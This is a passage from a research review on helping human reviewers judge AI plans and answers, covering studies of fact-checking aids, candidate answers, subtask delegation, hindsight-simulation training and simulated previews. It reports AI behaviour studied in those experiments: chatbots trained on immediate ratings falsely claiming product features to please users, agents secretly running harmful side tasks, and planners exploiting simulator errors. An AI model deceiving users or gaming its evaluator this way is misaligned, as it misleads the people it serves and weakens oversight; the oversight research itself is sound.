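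The team attributes this to raters having learned to do the assistant's work themselves. That is plausible, although better raters may also have been more likely to come back. Either way, an organisation can't test an aid once on new staff and assume it will keep helping them. People who approve plans for a living are more like the raters in the third round than those in the first, so the case for evidence-only help is weaker than it looks from the 91.3% figure. A stronger assistant might still find sources that experienced people would miss, but testing that would need a new experiment.

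### What sources can settle in a plan

The method needs claims that existing sources can confirm or contradict, and plans contain many of them. For example, the clinic's planner assumes that the new system can import the old system's files, and the supplier's documentation probably settles that. An assistant could find and quote the relevant paragraph, and the judge could decide without a verdict from the AI. Checking some premises, such as how many records the clinic holds, would require access to the clinic's own files, but the approach is the same.

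The claim that the export will finish before Saturday morning is different, because the export hasn't happened yet and no document can settle it. The assistant could usefully report how long other clinics' exports took, but the judge would still have to decide how similar those clinics were and what to expect this time.

Plans also consist largely of recommendations, which fact-checking can do little to evaluate. Under the raters' instructions, a recommendation counted as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held, so "Import the records on Saturday" would pass easily. Checking the plan's claims also wouldn't reveal that it has no way to return to the old system.

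Routing by confidence is also harder to use for plans. DeepMind could check that the AI was more accurate when it was more confident because it had correct answers for 1,918 sentences, and few organisations have nearly that many plans with known outcomes. They could still route a plan's factual premises this way, but small error rates add up. The AI's confident verdicts in this experiment were right about 92% of the time. If a plan depended on 20 such premises and the errors were independent, all 20 verdicts would be right only about a fifth of the time. A current model would do better, but a judge who never sees the confident verdicts can't catch the wrong ones.

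Some questions about a plan aren't factual, such as how much disruption on Monday the clinic would accept in return for a quicker move. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024), discussing an earlier blog post about the DeepMind research, argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values. One commenter replied that an AI able to predict a committee's response accurately would not need to consult the committee. Even if that is right, the clinic would have to trust the prediction, and an AI that consults people only when it is unsure might never ask the clinic what it wants.

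## Subtasks and candidate answers: two 2026 studies of assisted reviewers

Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind research, has since led two projects at SPAR, an AI safety mentorship programme, on other ways to help a reviewer without just giving them a verdict. Xu and colleagues published the first in May 2026. The second, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), followed in October and used newer models and tasks chosen for their relevance to AI safety. Both tested the same two aids.

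In candidate-answer assistance, the model shows its most likely answers with a short reason for each, and the person decides. Someone judging the clinic's plan might see a short case for approving it and another for rejecting it. Seeing a second answer is meant to help the person notice when the first is wrong.

In subtask delegation, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. For the clinic, it might work out how long the export should take and ask a person whether the front desk could manage on paper for a morning. This should direct people's effort to where the model is least reliable. Subtask delegation resembles claim decomposition, except that the model also decides which parts need a person.

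### Candidate answers to questions the AI finds hard

Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included science questions, logic puzzles, factual questions, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which people had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. They tested the aids only on the 191 items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the kind that confidence-based routing sends to people. They used some of these for calibration and reported results on the other 122.

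Individuals working alone answered 28.4% of these items correctly. When shown GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, they got 38.3% right, about the same as the model by itself (37.7%). The gain was smaller with majority voting: the majority was right on 35.2% of items without help and 38.5% with it.

About two thirds of the individual gain came from the 46 items the model answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were not very good at telling whether the model was right.

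Xu and colleagues also read through the items to see when the suggestions helped. In questions about long stories, a suggestion gave people something specific to look for, and checking it took much less work than finding the answer. When a task was tedious, people tended to rely on the suggestion and skip the careful work that would have shown it was wrong. They also seemed to anchor on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

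### How the subtasks lost the question

In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine subtasks, answered each one, and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five, and could change its answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer, so people never answered the original question directly.

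The results depended heavily on the type of question. These are majority-vote results, and the numbers of items are very small.

| Type of question | Items | People alone | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions needing web search | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Detecting deception (three sources) | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |
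| All 122 items | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

The factual questions suited the method best. Many required finding and combining several separate facts, so they split naturally into lookups, and people handled nearly half of the subtasks. The combined result was better than what either people or the model achieved alone, though a difference of two items out of 20 is weak evidence.

On long stories, the subtasks raised the score mainly by replacing the person's reading with the model's. GPT-5-mini left only 0.5% of those subtasks to people, and the final accuracy was the same as the model's alone.

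The method failed completely on deception. Xu and colleagues found that the model had split up the topic of each conversation instead of the question asked about the conversation. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none on the tutor's behaviour. In another, an agent was secretly moving money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and confidently answered them all.

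GPT-5-mini got 14 of these 17 items right when asked directly, so the problem was not that it couldn't recognise suspicious behaviour. Random yes-or-no guesses would have got about half of them right, which suggests that the combined answers often weren't verdicts on the assistant's behaviour.

A model could easily do the same to a plan. If asked to break down the clinic's weekend move, it might produce sensible questions about exports, imports and training, all drawn from the plan's text. A person who answers only those questions might never consider whether the clinic should go ahead, which depends on the whole plan.

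Xu and colleagues saw no sign of over-reliance with subtasks. They suggest this was because people did not see the model's answers directly, but the interface did show the model's answers to the subtasks. It may matter more that GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer, which makes the result a poor measure of what people themselves believed.

### A larger test

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions: no help, candidate answers and subtasks. The eight datasets covered areas such as deception, fairness, factual accuracy and unsafe actions by AI agents. The team chose tasks that were still difficult for models, since a person can add little where a model is nearly always right.

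The team also changed both aids in response to the earlier problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 now supplied up to three candidate answers in random order, without showing its confidence in each. For subtasks, Gemini 3 Flash first stated the overall objective, then explained how each subtask related to it. It measured its confidence by the consistency of its answers, as DeepMind's assistant had. People then reviewed the final answer themselves.

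Subtasks no longer made people worse at detecting deception. On 106 transcripts of AI agents, some of which had secretly carried out a harmful side task, people got 71.7% right with subtasks and about 61% without help. On a second deception dataset, they got 48.0% right with subtasks and 46.9% without help. So much had changed, including the model, that it is hard to say what caused the improvement. Gemini alone also scored 71.7% on the agent transcripts.

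The table shows results for all eight datasets, using the most common answer among the three people who judged each item. Each aid is compared with the model that supplied it. The accuracies for items the model got right are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| | No help | With the aid | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers** | | | |
| When Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% | +7.3 |
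| When Sonnet was wrong (catch rate) | 36.7% | 20.6% | −16.1 |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | −0.8 |
| **Subtasks** | | | |
| When Gemini was right | 78% | 89% | +11.5 |
| When Gemini was wrong (catch rate) | 36.2% | 21.8% | −14.4 |
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% | +2.0 |

Both aids cut the rate at which people caught Sonnet's mistakes by around two fifths. People corrected about 500 mistakes without help, but only about 280 with candidate answers. This drop isn't visible in overall accuracy, which barely changed with candidate answers and rose slightly with subtasks.

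The overall figure hides this because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, which gives the improvement there nearly twice the weight of the loss elsewhere:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

If the model had been right 80% of the time, the same two changes would have raised overall accuracy by 2.6 points. For subtasks, the weighted gain of 7.3 points already exceeds the weighted loss of 5.3 points.

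The averages also combine very different datasets. Both aids raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions, drawn from legislation and medical sources, about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. Presumably most people don't know the relevant rules and could learn them from the model. But on factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points.

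### Correct alternatives that people passed over

Candidate answers can improve the catch rate only if people choose the right alternative when the model's top answer is wrong, and they rarely did. When the top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on one deception dataset, and 16% of the time on a dataset about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred.

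People could not see the model's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to its top answer. Most likely, the model's reasons revealed the ranking. A model can usually write a more convincing reason for an answer it rates as likely to be correct than for one it included only to complete a list.

Shi and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked an assistant which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The assistant chose "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. All three people working without help recognised the second reply as deceptive. Sonnet gave a 95% probability to the answer that it was not deceptive, arguing that the assistant really didn't know the user's gender. It mentioned the earlier assumption only in its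 case for the other answer. Two of the three people who saw both answers chose the wrong one.

The team picked this example because the aid had a large effect, so it isn't typical. But it shows how a reviewer can see the correct objection on the screen and still choose another answer. Someone judging a plan could see "the clinic has no way back" listed as the second candidate answer and still approve the plan because the case for approval was more fluent.

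The May experiment did not find a similar fall in the catch rate. One possible reason is that it used only items on which the model was unsure, where its second answer was more likely to be a plausible alternative to its first. The October items included many on which the model was confidently wrong. The assistant that wrote the candidate answers in May could also search the web.

### Subtasks that arrive already answered

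Subtask delegation gave people very little of the independent work it is supposed to provide. On the largest dataset, 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank, so people were mostly reviewing answers instead of supplying them.

The system gives a subtask to the person only if the model's repeated answers disagree. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the person receives the wrong answer already filled in. The person is therefore least likely to be asked about some of the errors that most need an independent check.

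In one example from the chatbot replies, a user was worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art form. The two replies shared much of their text, but the first engaged with the user's point while the second opened with general reassurance. The user preferred the first, as did all three people working without help. Gemini filled in subtasks asking which reply offered "more empathetic and detailed validation" and which was better overall, and chose the second both times. All three people using the subtasks then chose the second reply.

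People with help also took between 57 and 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 for people without it. Most of the steps restated a preference the model already had, so time spent is a poor sign of independent judgement, even though it might have looked like careful deliberation to an observer. Across the datasets, large increases in time did not reliably come with better answers.

Subtasks can also mislead people when the model can answer the question correctly. Another question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain Danish singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini by itself correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the subtasks showed people individual facts instead of that answer. Each of the three people started from a different filled-in producer and reached a different wrong director. In one session Gemini generated Refn as a candidate, but with only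 60% confidence, and left the space blank.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate online studies during July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people to conditions at random, so some of the difference could come from who took part. But both aids raised accuracy where the model was right and lowered it where the model was wrong. Differences in ability alone are unlikely to explain this pattern, because a group of generally weaker raters would probably have done worse on both kinds of item.

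Each aid also came from only one model, for budget reasons. Subtasks did better than candidate answers overall, but that might be due to a difference between Gemini and Sonnet. This evidence isn't enough to choose between the two methods.

Neither assistant could search the web, but the versions of the models used for comparison could on the factual and cultural questions. The advice people saw was therefore sometimes worse than the model's answer in the comparison, which probably explains much of the 26-point fall on factual questions. People working without help may have looked things up, though nobody recorded whether they did, and people who saw plausible candidate answers may have felt less need to.

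The team also nearly published two false results. On the cultural questions, its software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers, but only 0.08% of the answers given with subtasks, because people had typed them in an unexpected format. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset. On the factual questions, older data had given the unassisted condition about seven votes per item instead of three, which made it look stronger than it was. The researchers corrected and disclosed both problems, but an unnoticed error of this size could easily reverse the result of a smaller study.

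### Unsafe plans for a household robot

One of the eight datasets is about plans. It comes from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a set of tasks for a robot in a simulated home. The "detailed" tasks name the objects and actions involved and average about five steps, though a very short one is to find a vase and break it. Half of the detailed tasks are hazardous. In the October study, people had to decide whether the robot should carry out the task or refuse.

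People rejected the detailed unsafe plans 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on the safe plans rose with either aid.

Together, the two changes suggest that the aids made people more willing to accept tasks. People working alone were fairly cautious. They correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, whereas Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted. They also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one safe task that they accepted. Sonnet's advice would therefore have moved them towards acceptance, which helps with safe plans but does harm with unsafe ones. This is probably a bad tradeoff for a household robot, because a refused chore usually does much less harm than a fire.

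Sonnet was also less accurate on these tasks than the people it was helping. On the items reserved for testing, which include some longer tasks, it scored 78.3% alone, people scored 84.7% alone, and people with its candidate answers scored 82.6%. Its answers pulled people's accuracy down towards its own. A stronger model might well raise their accuracy, but an organisation would have to know that the model was better at this kind of judgement, and could not infer this from the model's general ability.

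This is the most direct evidence so far of an AI aid making people worse at rejecting bad plans, but it is rather fragile. Only 11 people judged this dataset without help, compared with 21 who had candidate answers and 43 who had subtasks. The 11 must have judged about 175 items each on average, so one or two unusually cautious people could have raised the unassisted score considerably. Some labels are also debatable. For example, Shi and colleagues mention a task to slice a potato "without guidance", which the robot was supposed to refuse.

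The plans are also much simpler than most that an organisation would want checked. The danger is usually visible in the instruction, and reviewers judge whether the robot should do the task at all, not whether the plan would work. That probably explains why people caught about 90% of the unsafe plans unaided, whereas participants in the experiment with everyday plans expressed distrust of only about 13% of the flawed ones. It is unclear how the aids would affect people who catch so few flaws unaided. They would have fewer correct judgements to lose, but also less reason to doubt the model.

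### Losing a useful second opinion

People can be useful reviewers even when they are less accurate than the model, if they make different mistakes. Across the October datasets, people working alone were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while the reverse was true of 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

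A second model was less useful than people for this purpose. On the test items, the correlation in correctness was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between a model and a group of people. If the correct answer were chosen whenever either member of a pair had it, pairing either model with people would give 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy, and pairing the two models would give 74.9%. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

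The aids removed much of this advantage by making people's mistakes more like the model's. With candidate answers, the share of items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. Even if someone could always pick the right answer whenever Sonnet or the assisted people had it, accuracy would therefore reach only about 72.5%. An organisation that shows its reviewers the model's answers and then treats their agreement as independent confirmation would count much of the same evidence twice.

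No one knows how to make that perfect selection either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and reviewers. Even with whichever selection rule did best on the test items, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the person and the model throughout. On the unsafe robot tasks, a rule that compared how consistent the answers were missed 39 cases where people could have corrected Sonnet, because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time.

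The team suggests two steps that were not part of the October study. The first is to record a person's own judgement before showing them any advice. The second is to provide evidence without a verdict, which avoided over-reliance in DeepMind's experiment.

### Subtasks that experts set in advance

People can choose the subtasks instead of leaving the choice to the model. In a controlled experiment reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which the creditor wanted to win because the defendant had not responded. Lawyers and court staff had drawn up a list, based on the law, of seven requirements each case had to meet, such as a sworn declaration and a last payment recent enough for the creditor to sue. The assistant recommended an answer for each requirement and highlighted the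 passages or tables in the case file that supported it.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it, and 25.9% faster. The largest gains were on requirements that took a lot of searching through documents. These results come from a different task and different people, so they can't show that a fixed list is better than one written by a model. But a fixed list rules out the failure with the gardening conversation, because the assistant can't leave out a question that the law requires someone to answer.

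## Simulated outcomes: training with hindsight feedback

Judges given subtasks and candidate answers must still imagine what would happen if the plan went ahead. Simulating the outcome reduces how much they have to imagine. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used simulated outcomes to train chatbots that give advice. Raters judge the advice only after seeing a simulation of what happened to someone who followed it.

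### Why immediate ratings reward false hopes

In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice as soon as they have read it. The value of advice about what to buy, or how to move a clinic's records, depends on what happens afterwards, so the rating is partly a prediction, based largely on the advice itself. If a chatbot claims that a television has a feature it lacks, the customer expects to be happy with it and gives a high rating, and training then makes such claims more common. The model ends up inventing or exaggerating good points and leaving out bad ones, which Liang and colleagues call "positive illusion".

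They distinguish two ways of valuing advice. Let *m* be the advice, *a* what the person does after reading it, and *U* how well things turn out for that person. In simplified form:

Foresight value = the *U* that the judge expects from *a*, having read *m*

Hindsight value = the *U* that a simulator predicts from *a*, without having read *m*

Advice can raise the foresight value by leading the person to a better choice or by making them expect more from the same choice. It can raise the hindsight value only by leading to a better choice. A false promise therefore no longer increases the chatbot's reward, and it reduces the reward if it leads to a bad purchase. This depends on the independence condition, which requires the simulator to produce the outcome separately from the advice. Liang and colleagues suggest meeting this condition by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

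The separation isn't complete, because the rater still sees the conversation along with the outcome. A charming chatbot might earn a slightly better rating than a blunt one, but it can no longer change what the rater knows about whether the television has the feature.

### Buying a television

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of three televisions, but the customer can't.

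| | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | 8K |
| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| Option C | $1,438 | 8K |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings correctly said that A and C had 8K resolution, but it claimed that B did too and recommended B as the most affordable choice. The customer bought B. An immediate rating would probably be high, because the customer still believed they had found a bargain. A rater who learned what the customer had actually bought would have good reason to mark the chatbot down. The chatbot trained with hindsight feedback correctly recommended C.

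Liang and colleagues score each purchase's true utility from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Option C therefore scores 1, and A would score 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or 0.77. Option B presumably scores −1, if an unstated resolution counts as failing the requirement.

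### Training on simulated customers

The team trained chatbots in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Every scenario had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models that are now very old. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory. The team trained on 10,000 of these comparisons in each setting, with no human ratings.

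Under partial hindsight, the judge received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased product met the requirement. Under full hindsight, which the paper calls oracle hindsight, it received complete information about the outcome. The table shows the results for one version of the shopping chatbot, with satisfaction converted to the same scale as utility.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
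|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been much better off buying nothing. Their average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something that failed their requirement, since no other result scores below zero. Hindsight feedback raised average utility modestly above zero. The highest achievable average was below 1 because some scenarios had no suitable product, and the best possible score in those was 0.

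Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for the restaurant and course chatbots. Hindsight training helped somewhat with tasks other than giving advice. On tests for invented facts, a model trained with hindsight feedback only on shopping averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 44% before training and 43% after ordinary RLHF.

Partial hindsight can hide the fact that a better option existed. In another of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the claim was also false. The customer overpaid by $180 and still scored 0.81. A judge who learned only that A's racks were adjustable would have no reason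 to complain. Similarly, a smooth Monday at the clinic wouldn't reveal that another plan could have achieved the same result for much less money.

The team also checked whether the simulated judge resembled real people. In ten scenarios, 30 people each dealt with two shops' chatbots and said which shop they preferred. The simulated judge's preference matched the majority's in all ten. This result is reassuring, but it is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%.

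### What the human study tested

The main human study tested two chatbots with 200 participants. One chatbot was trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Each participant shopped in one of ten scenarios, asked about the required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and then immediately rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

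| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The nearly equal ratings in the top row are the most important result for anyone who evaluates plans. People who had just received bad advice were about as satisfied as people who had received good advice, so an organisation that compared the two chatbots by user ratings would have found almost no difference between them.

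Immediate ratings were also more informative for the more honest chatbot, which was trained with hindsight. Among its users, higher immediate ratings went with higher true utility, but there was no significant relationship among users of the other chatbot. This suggests that training a planner to please its judge can make the judge's ratings less informative as well as the plans worse.

The differences in utility and regret are large and statistically very significant, though the tests probably overstate the precision. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so the 200 people saw each chatbot's replies to only ten scenarios. The chatbot trained with hindsight did consistently better across the scenarios, so this limitation is unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

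However, the participants never saw a simulated outcome. They learned whether the product really met their need, according to the shop's own data. One model had used the simulation earlier, during training, to judge another. So the study shows that people get better advice from a chatbot trained this way. It doesn't test whether people judge advice better when they see a simulation of what would follow, which the clinic would need to know. A test of that would have to include some wrong simulations and count how often they led people to approve a bad plan.

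### The claim about the AI's own world model

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight feedback works even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. They argue that the world model's errors don't depend on what the AI tells the user, so the AI has no incentive to distort the simulation. The last row of the training results supports the claim. The chatbot's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model did, yet utility still rose from −0.71 to 0.12.

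The formal proof in the paper covers something narrower. It concerns how far into the future the judge can see. If the judge sees *N* steps, the error in comparing two AI policies is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) ÷ (1 − γ).

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the best and worst possible results of a single step. With γ = 0.9 and results between 0 and 1, the total can be at most 10. The error could be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, but no more than about 0.05 after 50. A longer view therefore helps if what the judge sees is correct, but the proof doesn't bound the error caused by a simulator that gets those steps wrong.

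Even in the shop, independence removes only the chatbot's incentive to corrupt the simulation, not its incentive to exploit mistakes already in it. If the simulator wrongly treats Option B as having 8K resolution, the chatbot can't change that, but it earns a good rating every time it persuades someone to buy B. This probably did little harm in the experiments, because simulating a purchase mostly meant comparing a product's features with a requirement. Simulating a weekend at the clinic would be much harder.

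### When the simulator has to read the plan

In the shop, the advice is separate from the purchase, so a simulator can work from the purchase alone. A plan is both the advice and the proposed action, so a simulator has to read it to predict what will happen if the clinic follows it. This means the planner always has some influence over the simulation.

Part of the independence can be saved. The clinic could remove the planner's explanations and assurances and give the simulator only the steps. If the plan says "import the records with our fully tested tool", the simulator should receive "import the records" and the name of the tool. The planner could then no longer improve the simulated Monday by describing its plan attractively. It could still improve it by choosing steps that the simulator is wrong about:

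simulated value of a plan = true value + the simulator's error about that plan

Suppose the weekend move is really worth 50 points to the clinic, and moving one department at a time is worth 70 (the numbers are invented). The simulator scores the gradual move correctly, but it doesn't account for the import tool being unable to read the old files, so it gives the weekend move 80 points. No deception is involved, but the planner picks the worse plan because the simulator's mistake gave it the higher score. The more plans a planner tries, the more likely it is to find one with a large error in its favour.

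*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in simple simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner generated 300 action sequences, used a learned world model to predict where each would lead, and kept the best 30 as the basis for the next round's sequences. After 11 rounds, the chosen plans worked on 56% of the 148 problems. This fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. By round 30, the planner had solved 122 problems at some point, but its chosen plans no longer worked on 64 of them.

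The world model predicted about equally good results for the plans that failed and the plans that worked, so its predictions gave almost no warning of failure. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that this happens because a search for good predicted outcomes tends to reach situations that were rare or absent in the model's training, where its predictions are poor.

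These were movement and manipulation tasks with no language and no human judge. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of task, planner and world model. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. On the two-room task, the failed plans also exploited faulty labels in the training data. Still, the same mechanism could cause problems wherever a planner uses a simulator to search extensively for plans.

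Tian and colleagues also found a partial remedy. A small network estimates which movements would have produced the predicted situations, and the planner penalises plans whose actual movements don't match. This raised success on the two-room task from 39% to 76%. A rough equivalent for the clinic would be to show someone only the simulated Monday and ask what must have happened over the weekend. If their answer includes a successful test of the import tool that isn't in the plan, the simulator has filled in a missing step. It is unknown whether this would work for written plans.

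### Mistakes that the planner and simulator share

Even if nothing is searching for weaknesses in the simulation, it can be wrong in the same way as the plan. If one model writes the clinic's plan and simulates the result, it will probably assume both times that the import tool works. The simulated Monday will then go smoothly, and the judge may take this as confirmation of the plan. Using a different model for the simulation would help, but even models from different companies can share tendencies.

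One such tendency is optimism. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 language models for the chances of both success and failure in the same scenarios, and 14 of them leaned towards the good outcome. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that generates videos of robot actions. Given an instruction stating that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, the model produced a video of the robot lifting it cleanly, probably because it was trained mostly on successful lifts. This is a single case, but a simulator that turns a stated failure into a success would be of little use for finding flaws in a plan.

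Other people's actions are a further source of error. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models as simulators for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret. Their best model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it had everybody's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when it had just one player's, as a player would. In the phases where players' moves interacted most, accuracy fell from 30.8% to 1.8%. The measure is harsh, because one misplaced piece counted as a failure, but the models also overestimated how often a player's plan would succeed. The clinic's plan similarly depends on a software supplier, the front-desk staff and the number of patients who come on Monday.

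Judging by outcomes also brings back a risk MONA was meant to avoid, which is rewarding a step that works for a bad reason, like the hidden signals in the loan summaries. RLHS has good reason to use outcomes anyway, because people's expectations are easy to manipulate. But a simulated Monday might be calm because the plan had switched off the allergy warnings that usually interrupt the staff. A judge who saw only the calm would approve the plan, so a simulation also needs to show how the result came about.

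### Previewing an agent's possible futures

Simulation could also help people directly while they supervise an AI agent, as He and colleagues suggested after their experiment with everyday plans. He and Lim (2026) develop this idea in *From Control to Foresight*, where they propose simulation-in-the-loop. They argue that people who approve an agent's actions one at a time have control but little foresight, because they see only the path the agent proposes.

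Their example is a trip through several cities. The agent proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection, and a user who sees only this option may well approve it. A simulation would show the user several possible outcomes side by side. The agent's choice has a 30% risk of delay, while a later flight avoids that risk and costs $50 more. Another option lands at a different airport, which the user may not have considered. The user can then decide whether avoiding the risk of delay is worth $50.

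He and Lim discuss how far ahead a simulation should look, how many futures it should show and in how much detail. Looking further ahead reveals more consequences, but errors accumulate and the user has more to read. They acknowledge that a language model simulating its own future may invent things, miss important dependencies or be too optimistic. They argue for the approach but do not test it with users, so the 30% is only an illustration. If the same agent produced both the booking and the risk estimate, the user would be relying on its judgement for both.

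There is some evidence that people want previews. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, nearly everyone was dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. People may also want a preview of what the recipient will do next, but that is a prediction and could be wrong, unlike a preview of the email, which shows exactly what the agent will send.

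### What user tests have found

The existing user tests cover parts of this idea, but none directly measures whether simulated futures help people reject an agent's bad plans.

*Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested previews of people's own actions. The system used an augmented-reality headset to guide 24 people through digital painting, a computer game and making cocktails. Besides the next instruction, it could show what would go wrong if the person did a step differently. In painting, for example, a sun drawn on the background layer looks fine at first but is hard to move later. People with the full system completed more painting steps without error than people with basic guidance, and did better on a quiz than people whose guidance included only generated videos. These gains appeared only in painting, where each version had eight users, and the researchers call the comparisons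 exploratory.

In an earlier trial with six people, participants said they valued the previews but rarely opened them. One found the comparison of methods useful but said "I do not want to think about these things" during the task. When the designers put a warning about a likely mistake directly on the screen, the two people who used that version consulted it. A preview that the judge has to request may therefore go unused, particularly if the plan already looks fine.

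*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) used simulated outcomes to compare AI agents. It took recordings of 16 participants' own work with coding agents and replayed part of each session with three other agents, with a model simulating the user. Participants first predicted how the agents would rank, then read the replays without knowing which agent was which and ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice.

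This effect is about what chance would produce. If the two rankings were unrelated, around 13 of the 16 people would change their order and around 11 their first choice. The replays may have corrected people's expectations, or people may have ranked the anonymous agents more or less arbitrarily after at most three turns each. Kim and colleagues didn't check whether the new choices were better. Fourteen participants agreed that the replays would help them decide how to use coding agents, which shows that people can find a simulation persuasive whether or not it is right.

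Only one of these studies measured the approval of bad actions, and it used statements of consequences instead of simulations. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied 960 actions proposed by an AI agent. Half of the actions would break a restriction the user had set, often in a way visible only from earlier steps. For example, a harmless-looking attachment might contain data the user had said not to share.

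| What people saw | Bad actions approved | Acceptable actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence reduced bad approvals by about eight more points, but after adjustment the plausible range runs from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. People also took slightly less time with the statement than with the log. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad actions both with and without the statement.

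The design comes much closer to meeting the independence condition than a simulation by the planner would, because a separate recorder tracks what the agent did and never uses the agent's own account. The statement also leaves the verdict to the person, as the quotations did in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment. However, every statement in the user study was correct, so the results don't show what people would do with a wrong one. The statements also covered only what would follow directly from recorded facts, such as who would receive which data. The clinic could learn from a similar statement that the plan closes the old system before anyone has tried the import, but any claim about whether the import will work would still be a prediction.

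## Forecasts of whether a plan will work

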